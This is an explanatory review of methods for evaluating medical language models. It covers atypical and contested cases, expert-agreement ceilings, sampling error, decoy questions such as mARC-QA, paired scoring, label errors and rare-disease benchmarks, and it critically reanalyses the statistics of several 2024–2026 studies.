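|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 82% | 64% |
| Generated cases | 95% | 90% | 58% |
| Typical real cases | 91% | 91% | 60% |
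| All kinds of real cases | 90% | 91% | 74% |

On typical test cases, the copy trained on generated cases scores one point below the copy trained on all kinds of real cases. On atypical cases, it scores 16 points below that copy and six points below the base model, so the training made it worse there. The copy trained on typical real cases does almost as badly, which suggests that the generated cases did harm more because they are typical than because a model wrote them. A developer who tested only on generated cases would have ranked the copy trained on them first.

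Lago and colleagues made part of this comparison when they trained the same classifier on human and generated film reviews, but their accuracy figures cover all the real reviews together.

### The ceiling on contested cases

Suppose cardiologists split six to four on a case, and the label is the answer of one cardiologist drawn at random. A model that gives the majority answer matches the label 60% of the time, and no other strategy does better. A second randomly drawn cardiologist would match it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that scores 60% on such cases therefore does better than a typical expert would.

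The ceiling for a set of cases is the average share of experts who give the most popular answer to each case. Suppose a model scores 86% on agreed cases, where the ceiling is 95%, and 54% on contested cases, where the ceiling is 60%. Its score drops by 32 points, but it reaches about 90% of the ceiling on both sets, so nearly all of the drop comes from the lower ceiling.

If the label is the panel's majority answer instead, a model can score 100%, but a model that sides with four of the ten cardiologists is marked wrong. Land and Bikel argue that items without a stable best answer may be usable as training data, where the noise averages out over many examples, but are poor for ranking models. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest scoring consensus and contested cases separately, partly to distinguish a capable model from one that happens to agree with one group of physicians.

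The ceiling is an estimate, and small panels make it look too high. If a profession is evenly split, the larger side in a panel of ten will have 62% of the votes on average. Individual experts are also inconsistent. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Asking some panelists the same questions again weeks later would show how much of a split comes from this inconsistency.

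### Sampling error within a cell

Splitting a test into cells leaves fewer items in each. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 items and 50% accuracy this is 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way, and the interval for the difference between two such cells extends about 20. Narrowing the interval for a single cell to five points either way would take about 384 items.

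Comparing two models on the same items is usually more precise, because the difficulty of the items affects both scores similarly. Running a model repeatedly on the same 50 cases reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't make up for having only 50 cases.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a pilot in which GPT-4.1-nano chose between two diagnoses, with nine trials in each reported cell. When the evidence moderately favoured one diagnosis but included conflicting information, the model was right 44.4% of the time with an average confidence of 72.8%. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because with four right answers out of nine, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%, even if the trials were independent. The cell was also the worst in the table, and the worst of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the problem.

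### The German M2 examination

In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT*, Kirchberger (2026) tested ChatGPT on all 316 questions from the autumn 2024 M2, a German state examination for medical students. In November 2025 he pasted each question, including any images, into a new chat and checked whether the model chose the official answer. The study platform AMBOSS rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how tens of thousands of students did on it.

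| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Easiest level | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Hardest level | 81.3% | 78.1% |
| Change in the odds of a right answer per level | × 0.58 | × 0.52 |

Each step up the scale almost halved GPT-5 Instant's odds of answering correctly (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.38 to 0.72). This trend is well supported, but the accuracy at the top level is less certain. GPT-5 Instant apparently missed seven of the 32 questions at that level, which is compatible with a true accuracy between 61% and 89%.

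Kirchberger then gave the 27 questions that GPT-5 Instant had missed to GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons at length, and it answered 13 of them correctly. This brought the combined score to 95.6%. The combined score does not measure GPT-5 Thinking's own accuracy, because it was not given the questions that GPT-5 Instant had answered correctly and might have missed some of them. Selecting the 27 questions also required an answer key, which would not be available outside an examination.

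The difficulty ratings cannot show whether typicality was the cause. Students may find a question hard because the patient is unusual, the drug is obscure, or the question asks which statement is false. Kirchberger attributes the errors on the 16 questions that both fast models missed mainly to multi-step reasoning and this negative phrasing, though he also says the next task is to find the causes of the errors. Every question had one official answer, so the results don't show how the models handle contested cases.

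The study recorded the models' response times but not their stated confidence. GPT-5 Instant took a median of two seconds on questions it got wrong and one second on those it got right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was equally quick whether it was right or wrong.

### Complexity in cardiac surgery

Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, used open questions. Three senior surgeons wrote 15 scenarios with reference answers, and five models responded to them. Five other surgeons, who didn't know which model had written each response, judged the responses on ten yes-or-no criteria such as patient safety. The weighted criteria gave a score from 0 to 1. The judges first scored the responses without the reference answers, then saw those answers and could revise their scores.

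The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a median score of 0.896, and the weakest, a medical version of Llama 3, had 0.521. All five models are now old, so the differences between scenarios matter more here than the scores themselves. The models averaged 0.875 and 0.913 on two scenarios with a textbook course and standard management, but 0.458 and 0.430 on two of the most complex.

The three surgeons who wrote the scenarios rated their complexity afterwards. If they knew which scenarios the models had failed, this could have influenced their ratings. But the ratings did not simply follow the scores. One scenario, on choosing the size of a ring to repair a heart valve, scored only 0.542, although its complexity rating of 9.3 fell between those of the two highest-scoring scenarios (8.0 and 10.0). Four of the five models chose a ring 6 to 8 millimetres too small. Even with unbiased ratings, 15 scenarios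 could show only a rough relationship between complexity and score.

The judges agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards. These values don't show which scenarios were contested, because the judges assessed the models' answers without first answering the questions themselves.

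After seeing the reference answers, the judges changed 7.6% of their ratings from yes to no and 2.6% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons tend to accept plausible but flawed answers. Some judges may instead have deferred to the reference answer on points where they had good reason to disagree. Having a panel answer each scenario before seeing any model's response would help distinguish these explanations.

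### Other explanations for a low score

A model may fail an atypical case because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Three of the lowest-scoring surgical scenarios concerned patients born with heart defects, whose care is a narrow subspecialty that training data may cover poorly. A developer can check for this by asking the model about the decisive fact directly and by including a typical case of the same disease. If the model gets the fact and the typical case right but the atypical case wrong, a lack of knowledge is a much less likely explanation.

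Atypical cases may also take more words to describe, and the extra length could cause errors. Adding irrelevant findings to the typical cases can make the lengths equal. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) made a similar check by comparing the quality of 100 typical and 100 atypical medical images. The quality was similar, but GPT-5's accuracy was 36 points lower on the atypical images. The gap grew to 46 points when each anatomical variant counted equally, instead of each image, so the mix of cases within a cell can change the result.

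Label errors are also more common in test sets chosen by failure rate. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection that people have since relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the photographs that one classifier missed and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers missed. This last group contained about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were photographs of a single object with a correct label, which is what a developer would want in a hard test.

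Hard text questions have the same problem. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of very difficult academic questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Language models helped with the review, so some of the new answers may be biased towards those that models tend to give.

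Human checking seems to limit labelling errors in hard test sets. To build one such set, ImageNet-A, people took photographs that a classifier had misclassified and removed the unclear ones. Guo found that about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. In a stratified test, the expert panel can check the labels. If nine of ten experts give an answer that differs from the label, the developer should suspect the label.

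Rarity is easy to confuse with atypicality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define them separately:

Atypicality of an input x: −max_y log P(x | y)

Atypicality of a class y: −log P(y)

The first value is high when x would be an unusual member of every class, and the second is high when the class is rare. A textbook case of a rare disease is a typical input from an atypical class, while a heart attack without chest pain is an atypical input from a common class. If the atypical cell contains mostly rare diseases, a low score may only mean that the model has seen few examples of them. Drawing the typical and atypical cases from the same diseases avoids this problem.

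If a developer builds the hard cells from cases that one model failed, the ranking of models may depend on which model was chosen. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a similar method on four language datasets with 18 models. For each model in turn, they removed the items that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text. With the strongest model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on a task where most had scored 80% to 90%. But the ranking changed with the choice of filter, and all but the weakest models fell several places when they were the filter. Human annotators also agreed less on the remaining items, so the method mixes atypical cases with contested ones.

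Requiring many models to fail makes the set less unfair to any one of them, but Guo's results suggest that it also concentrates label errors. Selecting cases by expert ratings avoids both problems but takes more expert work. If 5% of a pool is atypical and the panel agrees on four fifths of those cases, a developer needs a pool of 1,250 cases to find 50 that are atypical and have an agreed answer. The typicality raters have to read all 1,250, but the panel needs to answer only the 60 or so rated as atypical, plus a sample of the typical ones.

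## Decoy cases that turn on one atypical detail

Searching a pool for atypical cases is slow when only a few in a hundred qualify. A test writer can instead build decoy cases, which resemble a familiar type but have a different answer because of one detail. A decoy looks typical to anyone who misses that detail, so a model that judges cases by their resemblance to a prototype will probably answer wrongly and with high confidence.

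### The Einstellung effect

Decoy cases rely on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one, people had to measure 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3. They could fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with the same solution, they were given jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised method fails here because it gives 42. Filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units works, but many people did not find this solution. People who had not practised rarely had trouble with it.

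Familiar patterns can mislead experts too. Merim Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position that could be won by a familiar sequence or by a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares used in the familiar sequence.

In a language model's training text, the same cues often lead to the same conclusions. If the model has learned these links too rigidly, a question that contains a familiar cue but rules out the usual conclusion should expose this.

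### Three ways to build a trap

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team wrote the questions and kept those that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate, so a model's errors are less likely to come from missing knowledge.

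Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that makes the usual conclusion impossible. Others leave out something the doctor needs to know, such as part of the patient's history, and offer "seek more information" as an option. The usual treatment looks plausible here, but nothing in the case yet justifies it.

The remaining design puts a measurement near a familiar cut-off and adds context that changes it. In an invented example, a patient with severe chronic lung disease has a blood oxygen saturation of 90%. Doctors would give most patients oxygen at that level, but the usual target for this patient is 88% to 92%, so the right answer is not to give it.

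### The patient with no brain

The best-known question describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant (a blood thinner), is less alert than expected and has anencephaly, a birth defect in which most of the brain never forms. The options include a CT scan of the head and obtaining more clinical information.

Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, write out the logic. A clinician has a rule of thumb, which holds unless something overrides it:

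Anticoagulant(x) ⇒ suspect BrainBleed(x)

The clinician also has two pieces of background knowledge:

BrainBleed(x) → BrainPresent(x)

Anencephaly(x) → not BrainPresent(x)

A brain bleed requires a brain, and this patient has none, so the patient cannot have a bleed and the scan has no purpose. The drowsiness still needs an explanation, and its duration is unknown, so the right answer is to find out more. A test-taker who applies the rule of thumb without checking whether it fits this patient orders the scan.

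GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, failed a question about a patient without a brain. It argued that an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity might point to bleeding, although no such patient would have a normal recording. In another question, the blood pressure reading came from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure again on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

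The question's logic is sound, but it simplifies the medicine. Babies with anencephaly often have part of a brainstem, and most die within days. Kim and colleagues note that none of their patients is an infant, so a doctor who knows the condition may first react to how absurd the question is, rather than how difficult.

### Results from December 2024

Kim and colleagues compared models available in December 2024 with five physicians, three of them in internal medicine. The physicians averaged 66%, with a standard error of about five points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. All four scores were significantly below the physicians' average. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, so haste may have lowered their scores.

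To measure confidence, the team asked each model every question 15 times and changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. A model's confidence in an answer was the share of runs in which it gave that answer, so 14 of 15 runs would mean a confidence of 0.93. The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.93, the penalty would be 0.004 if the answer was right and 0.87 if it was wrong. The models were overconfident, and the smaller ones more so.

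This measure may exaggerate overconfidence. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, which makes a model return its most probable answer every time. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.4 and the other four 0.15 each would probably choose the same option in all 15 runs, since a ten-day difference in age hardly matters. The measure would then record full confidence even though the model was quite unsure.

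### The 20 questions that most physicians missed

On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians answered incorrectly. The physicians' accuracy was 36% on these questions and 73% on the other 80. Kim and colleagues used the 20 questions to check whether the benchmark was flawed. They called a model confidently correct on a question if it was right in at least 11 of 15 runs, and confidently wrong if it was right in at most four. DeepSeek-R1 was confidently correct on nine of the 20 and confidently wrong on eight.

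Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced mixed answers rather than confident ones. This holds for ambiguous questions but not for mislabelled ones. In Land and Bikel's audit of benchmark labels, strong models often agreed on an answer that the label marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also read the eight questions that both the model and the physicians had missed and found no systematic fault, which is better evidence that the questions were sound.

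The 20 questions may not even be unusually hard for physicians. If each of the five had a 66% chance of answering any question correctly, a majority would miss about 22 of the 100 by chance, and the group's average accuracy on those 22 would be about 35%. The actual figures, 20 questions and 36%, are almost the same. Some questions are surely harder than others, but five people are too few to show which. A new group of physicians might do much better than 36% on the same 20.

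### The January 2026 follow-up

Shidara and colleagues, who include most of the original researchers, gave the same questions to newer models and compared the models' scores with those of the same five physicians. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran at their highest effort setting. Four of the reasoning models did not differ significantly from the physicians: Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest score (75%), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast. Non-reasoning models still did poorly.

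The five best models were confidently correct on 11 to 14 (55% to 70%) of the 20 questions that most physicians had missed. The table compares the best model of each study.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (first study) | Claude Opus 4.1 (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 52% | 75% |
| The 20 questions: confidently correct | 9 | 11 |
| The 20 questions: confidently wrong | 8 | 5 |
| The 20 questions: mixed answers | 3 | 4 |

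GPT-5.1 also avoided o1's mistake about the amputated limb. Its answer was to treat the patient according to his condition without repeating the measurement. The newer reasoning models were better calibrated, although some overconfidence remained, especially in small models.

Shidara and colleagues suggest that strong models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people are. The evidence is weak because they chose the 20 questions based on the physicians' errors, so part of the models' advantage would disappear with a new panel of physicians. The results also don't clearly show that the best model, Claude, outperforms physicians on the whole test. Claude's reported 95% interval is 73.8% to 76.3%, but this seems to cover only variation between runs. With 100 questions, the choice of questions adds about 8.5 points of uncertainty either way. The physicians' interval is 55% to 75%.

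The follow-up is still strong evidence against the claim that language models can only match patterns. A model that could only follow familiar cues should choose the trap in most of these questions, but Claude Opus 4.1 answered three quarters correctly. The original study attributed the failures partly to next-token training, which favours familiar continuations. The newer models also start from next-token training, so it does not make the failures inevitable.

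The results still support the weaker claim that models sometimes follow a familiar cue when they should not. Claude Opus 4.1 was still confidently wrong on five of the 20 questions.

### Altered ethics puzzles

Shelly Soffer and colleagues reported a similar failure in medical ethics in July 2025. According to Mount Sinai, the New York institution that led the work, they gave several commercial models altered versions of well-known puzzles and dilemmas. In one puzzle from the 1970s, a boy is hurt in a car crash with his father, and the surgeon says "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version stated that the father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

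Another case began as a dilemma about parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

Mount Sinai's account gives no counts, so it is evidence that the error occurs, but not of how often. The models are also more than a year old. These puzzles appear many times in training text in nearly the same words, so a model may recall one text instead of matching the case to a type, which would fit exemplar theory better than prototype theory. No single famous text describes patients with a kidney stone, so an error on the surgeon puzzle may not predict an error on a patient.

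PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a study in which altering familiar answer patterns in ordinary exam questions also reduced accuracy, sometimes by more than half. The Decoder reports that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than others on minimally changed questions, which fits the results of the mARC-QA follow-up.

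### Scoring decoys in pairs

A model can get a decoy wrong because it fixates on the familiar answer, lacks the knowledge, misreads the question or fails to produce a usable answer. Three models tuned for medicine scored close to 0% on mARC-QA because their responses were off topic. Random guessing would score about 20%, so fixation alone is a poor explanation of their scores.

A test writer can separate fixation from general error by pairing each decoy with its original, an ordinary case that differs in one decisive detail. Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs and gets 90 originals and 60 decoys right, including both cases in 55 pairs.

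| | Decoy right | Decoy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy over all 200 cases is 75%, but the model gets both cases right in only 55% of the pairs. Suppose that 32 of the 40 wrong decoys receive the original's answer, all in pairs where the model got the original right. The model then gives a fixated answer in 32 of the 90 pairs with a correctly answered original, or 36%. The other eight wrong decoys receive some third answer, which looks more like general error.

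A second model also gets 60 decoys right, but only 65 originals. In the 65 pairs where it gets the original right, it gives the original's answer to eight decoys, so its fixation rate is 8/65, or 12%. Although the two models score the same on decoys, the first model's errors come mostly from missing the changed detail, while the second model is weaker at diagnosis.

Some of the first model's 32 errors would have happened without fixation. If it made errors on 10% of the decoys, as it does on the originals, and spread them evenly over four wrong options, two or three decoys would receive the original's answer. The real number would be somewhat higher, because the original's answer is usually the most plausible wrong option. A test writer can estimate this number by adding a third version that changes an equally prominent detail but keeps the same correct answer. If the model often changes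 its answer on this version, it is unstable as well as fixated.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used this kind of scoring on 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. From structured patient data, they chose patients for whom a rival diagnosis was almost as probable as the correct one. A language model then made each decoy by replacing the findings that separated the two diseases, so that the rival became correct. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs, and 96.1% met the standard. The team reports that leading models diagnosed the originals well but often repeated the original diagnosis for the decoys.

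GPT-5, one of the models tested, ignored the key symptoms in over 35% of its errors, mentioned them but analysed them too little in 43%, and explained them away to keep its first diagnosis in 22%. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the errors that mention the symptoms, but all three add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors.) This breakdown matters for reducing fixation, because telling a model to look for contrary evidence may help when it overlooks a symptom but do little when it explains the symptom away.

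Fixation rates are hard to compare between models, because each model's rate covers only the pairs where it got the original case right. For a weak model, these may be mostly the easy pairs. Comparing two models on only the pairs where both got the original case right avoids this problem.

Paired cases can also reveal changes in a model's confidence when its answer stays the same. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits a finding in a case and measures how far the model's probability for a diagnosis shifts. Suppose a model gives a brain bleed a probability of 0.90, and the case is then edited to say that the patient has no brain. If the probability only falls to 0.88, the model has hardly used the new fact. A fall to 0.55 would still leave the answer wrong, but the model would be less sure of it. The method uses these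 shifts in a discussion between several copies of a model, each acting as a specialist. This improved average accuracy for all seven models the team tried.

### Seeing a trick in an ordinary case

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary case as a decoy. It might refuse to order a brain scan for a drowsy patient on an anticoagulant, even though the case lacks the atypical detail that would make the scan pointless. Paired scoring detects this mistake if the test writer also counts the original cases to which the model gives the decoy's answer.

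mARC-QA cannot detect it, because every question contains a trap. A test-taker who learned to distrust the obvious option would do well. "Seek more information" appears as an option in 53 of the 100 questions. If it were the right answer each time, a test-taker who always chose it and guessed on the other 47 questions would score about 62%, close to the physicians' 66%. Questions in which that option is available but wrong would prevent this strategy from working.

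Over-suspicion can do more harm than fixation when decoys are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are decoy cases, and a change to the model raises its accuracy on them from 60% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on the other 980 from 98% to 95%. The model then gets six more decoys right and about 29 more ordinary cases wrong. The change could still be worthwhile if missing a decoy is usually fatal and a false alarm leads only to a blood test.

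### Public questions in the training data

The mARC-QA questions are on a public website. A preprint about the benchmark, *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, appeared in February 2025, nine months before GPT-5.1 came out. Some of the models in the follow-up may therefore have been trained on the questions or on discussions of them.

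Models that had memorised the whole answer key should have scored higher than 75%. But some of the improvement could still come from partial exposure to the answer key, or from models having learned more generally that medical puzzles about missing brains are trick questions.

New questions written to the same designs would be the best check for memorised answers, but restoring the ordinary version of each public question takes less work. If the patient on the anticoagulant now has a normal brain, the right answer is the scan, and a model that has memorised "obtain more information" will get it wrong. An over-suspicious model would make the same mistake, so the test writer would also need new decoys to tell the two apart.

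### Pairs of real patients

Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet the cases in mARC-QA. They present it as a stress test for finding weaknesses and do not claim that it predicts performance in a clinic. This defence is fair, but it leaves open whether those weaknesses matter for real patients.

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real practice by finding pairs in the records of intensive-care patients. A model receives up to 448 measurements and other facts from a patient's first day and answers yes or no to whether the patient has a named diagnosis. In one task, the two patients in a pair have similar values on the 20 measurements most informative about the diagnosis, but only one has it. The model gets the pair right if it answers yes for that patient and no for the other.

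The table shows four of the 13 models, with two simple strategies for comparison. Getting exactly one patient in a pair right means giving both the same answer, so the last column, the share of pairs given identical answers, is twice the difference between the first two columns. This assumes that the first column counts both patients in every pair.

| | Single patients right | Both patients right | Same answer for both |
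|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 36.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.7% | 30.5% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 31.3% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.1% | 20.4% | 75% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Llama scored above chance on single patients but below chance on pairs. It gave both patients in a pair the same answer three times out of four.

Yu and colleagues take the low pair scores as evidence that models rely on statistical shortcuts, but most of the identical answers seem to be "no". Across all the tasks, GPT-4o recognised 50% of present diagnoses and correctly rejected 85% of absent ones. If the same rates hold for these pairs, it answered "no" for both patients in about 48% of pairs and "yes" for both in about 13%. Only a "yes" for both means that the healthy patient's resemblance to the sick one misled the model, while a "no" for both looks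 more like a general reluctance to diagnose.

The models' stated confidence supports this reading, because it contained information that the default cut-off of 0.5 for a "yes" didn't use. When the team lowered the cut-off to between 0.43 and 0.48, the models found 10 to 15 percentage points more of the diagnoses that were present.

Some of the pairs may be impossible to answer from the measurements given. The correct answers come from hospital diagnosis codes, and one of the diagnoses is wear in the neck vertebrae, which blood tests and vital signs can hardly reveal. The instructions also forbid the model from saying it is uncertain. Three physicians judged the measurements sufficient for reliable diagnosis, but they had contributed to the study, and their own scores on the pairs would have been stronger evidence than their opinion. The models tested are also much weaker than the best now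 available.

A second task pairs very different patients who share a diagnosis, so it tests whether models can recognize naturally atypical patients rather than decoys. Every model's accuracy was below 53%.

### Asking for the missing detail

mARC-QA lists seeking more information among the answers, whereas a doctor has to think of it unprompted and decide what to ask for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, published in July 2026, tested this with cases of blood cancer, letting 32 leading models request data in three rounds before they gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

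The best model was 68% accurate overall. Models that requested more of the available data tended to diagnose more accurately (correlation 0.69), but the share they requested fell from 57% to 26% in the final round. As a result, they often did not read the genetic results that determine the choice of treatment. Common errors included settling on a diagnosis too early and sticking with a first impression, as in the Einstellung effect.

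The models' written reasoning was little help in spotting these errors. It met the standard of a clinical reasoning rubric in 91% of cases, but its quality was not associated with whether the answer was right. The explanations that the researchers cite as signs of flexible reasoning in the mARC-QA follow-up therefore also call for caution, and they are weaker evidence than the change in scores.

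## Diagnosing atypical clinical presentations

Test writers design decoys to mislead, so a model's score on them does not measure how well it diagnoses the atypical patients doctors see. A more natural test uses real patients with unusual symptoms of common diseases, but such tests are scarce. Researchers have more often tested models on rare diseases, which are a separate problem.

### Atypical presentations and rare diseases

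A disease can be common or rare, and its presentation can be typical or atypical, so there are four combinations. The table gives an invented patient for each. Relapsing polychondritis is a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage, often in the ears, nose and windpipe.

| | Typical presentation | Atypical presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Common disease | A smoker with years of cough and worsening breathlessness from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | A man with appendicitis whose pain is not in the right lower abdomen |
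| Rare disease | A woman with relapsing polychondritis who has red, painful ears and a sunken nose | A man with relapsing polychondritis whose only complaint is a cough |

A model can do well on rare diseases with textbook symptoms and badly on common diseases with atypical symptoms, or the reverse. Suppose that among patients with the same complaint, 10,000 have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. The table shows how many patients in each group have each of two sets of findings.

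| | Common disease | Rare disease | More probable diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings A | 10 of 10,000 | 60 of 100 | Rare, by 6 to 1 |
| Findings B | 100 of 10,000 | 20 of 100 | Common, by 5 to 1 |

Both sets of findings occur far more often in the rare disease, so a model that diagnoses by resemblance alone will choose the rare disease each time. It will be right about most patients with findings A and wrong about most patients with findings B. A model that always names the common disease will make the opposite mistakes. A test of textbook rare diseases therefore favours the model that relies on resemblance, and a test of atypical common diseases is needed to reveal its errors.

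Results on rare genetic diseases fit this argument. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that can rank diseases by how closely a patient's features match those on record for each disease. On 5,213 published cases, Exomiser put the right disease first in 35.5% and the best language model did so in 23.6%. Software that only matches profiles was more accurate on this test, though it would be a poor guide to a common disease with atypical symptoms.

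The form of these cases also limits what they can show. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, for example, used templates to turn coded lists of features into 4,917 case descriptions, so a model did not have to pick the important findings out of a patient's story.

### COPD and relapsing polychondritis in Chinese models

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, compared how four Chinese models diagnosed a common disease, COPD, and a rare one, relapsing polychondritis. They used 28 cases of each from a national case database. Each model read the patient's history and ranked three possible diagnoses, then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

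| | COPD: first choice | COPD: final | Polychondritis: first choice | Polychondritis: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

The models did much worse on the rare disease, polychondritis, than on COPD, but this does not show how they would handle atypical COPD. The team chose cases with clear diagnoses and left out patients with other serious illnesses that could complicate diagnosis. Their paper still recommends caution in "rare or atypical cases", although the study was not designed to vary how typical the cases were. Because the team tested the models on only one rare disease and one common one, the gap may also reflect something particular to polychondritis, such as the number of organs it affects.

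Two raters read the 55 wrong final diagnoses in polychondritis cases and marked 61 errors. In 21, the model neglected negative evidence, such as a test result that should have ruled a disease out. In 14, it missed a specific feature of polychondritis. Only nine were what the paper calls frequency-based matching bias, in which the model identified the clues to polychondritis but still chose a more common disease.

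A preference for common diseases would often help a model diagnose an atypical case of a common disease, so training that preference away could make the model worse on such cases. Neglecting negative evidence would do harm in both situations, and it is similar to the fault that decoys expose.

Missing knowledge is at most part of the explanation. Doubao's accuracy on polychondritis more than doubled once it had the test results, so it must have had enough knowledge of the disease to recognise it from fuller evidence. The two weaker models may have had less.

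### Twenty-five cases from a Japanese journal

The most direct test of language models on atypical presentations is *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, March 2024). It used 25 cases from a Japanese journal for general physicians, all derived from real patients with common diseases. Two physicians graded each case from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (markedly atypical). The team then gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, the text of each case and asked it to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

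| Grade | Cases | Right disease first | Right disease in top five | A disease it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17% | 67% | Caffeine poisoning |
| 2 | 9 | 22% | 44% | Shingles |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 25% | Low blood sugar |
| 4 | 6 | 0% | 17% | Appendicitis |

The percentages come from the paper's summary table, which shows four grade 1 cases with the correct diagnosis in the model's top five. The case-by-case table shows five, because it includes an acute HIV infection that the model ranked fifth. The overall result in the text, 11 of 25, matches the case-by-case table. The grade 1 rate should therefore probably be 83%, which would make the decline steeper.

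With so few cases, some of the decline could be due to chance. Shikino and colleagues compared top-five accuracy in grades 1 and 2 with that in grades 3 and 4 and reported a p-value of 0.048. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.10 for the same comparison. A test for a steady trend across all four grades gives about 0.02 if grade 1 had five successes and about 0.06 if it had four. Accuracy probably did fall as the cases became less typical, but the study cannot show by how much.

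The diseases also differ between grades. An aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) may be harder to diagnose than asthma even when both are typical, and the study had no typical cases of either for comparison. The study also left out tables and images, which may have contained some of the evidence.

Writing the cases in Japanese may have lowered the scores slightly. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, gave five models 180 cases in English and French, and four of the five did better in English. For GPT-4-Turbo, the difference was half a point on an 18-point scale, and its final diagnoses were about equally accurate in both languages. Language is also a poor explanation for the decline between grades, because all 25 cases were in Japanese.

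The most serious limitation is that no physicians diagnosed the same cases for comparison. Each case came with a record of the doctors' initial misdiagnosis, so their first attempts would score zero. GPT-4's score was also low, with the right disease listed first in three of the 25 cases.

Selecting cases this way also makes errors likely even for a good diagnostician. If the early findings point to another disease, the most reasonable list of diagnoses will put that disease first and the true one further down. A panel of physicians reading the same text could have shown how often this happened.

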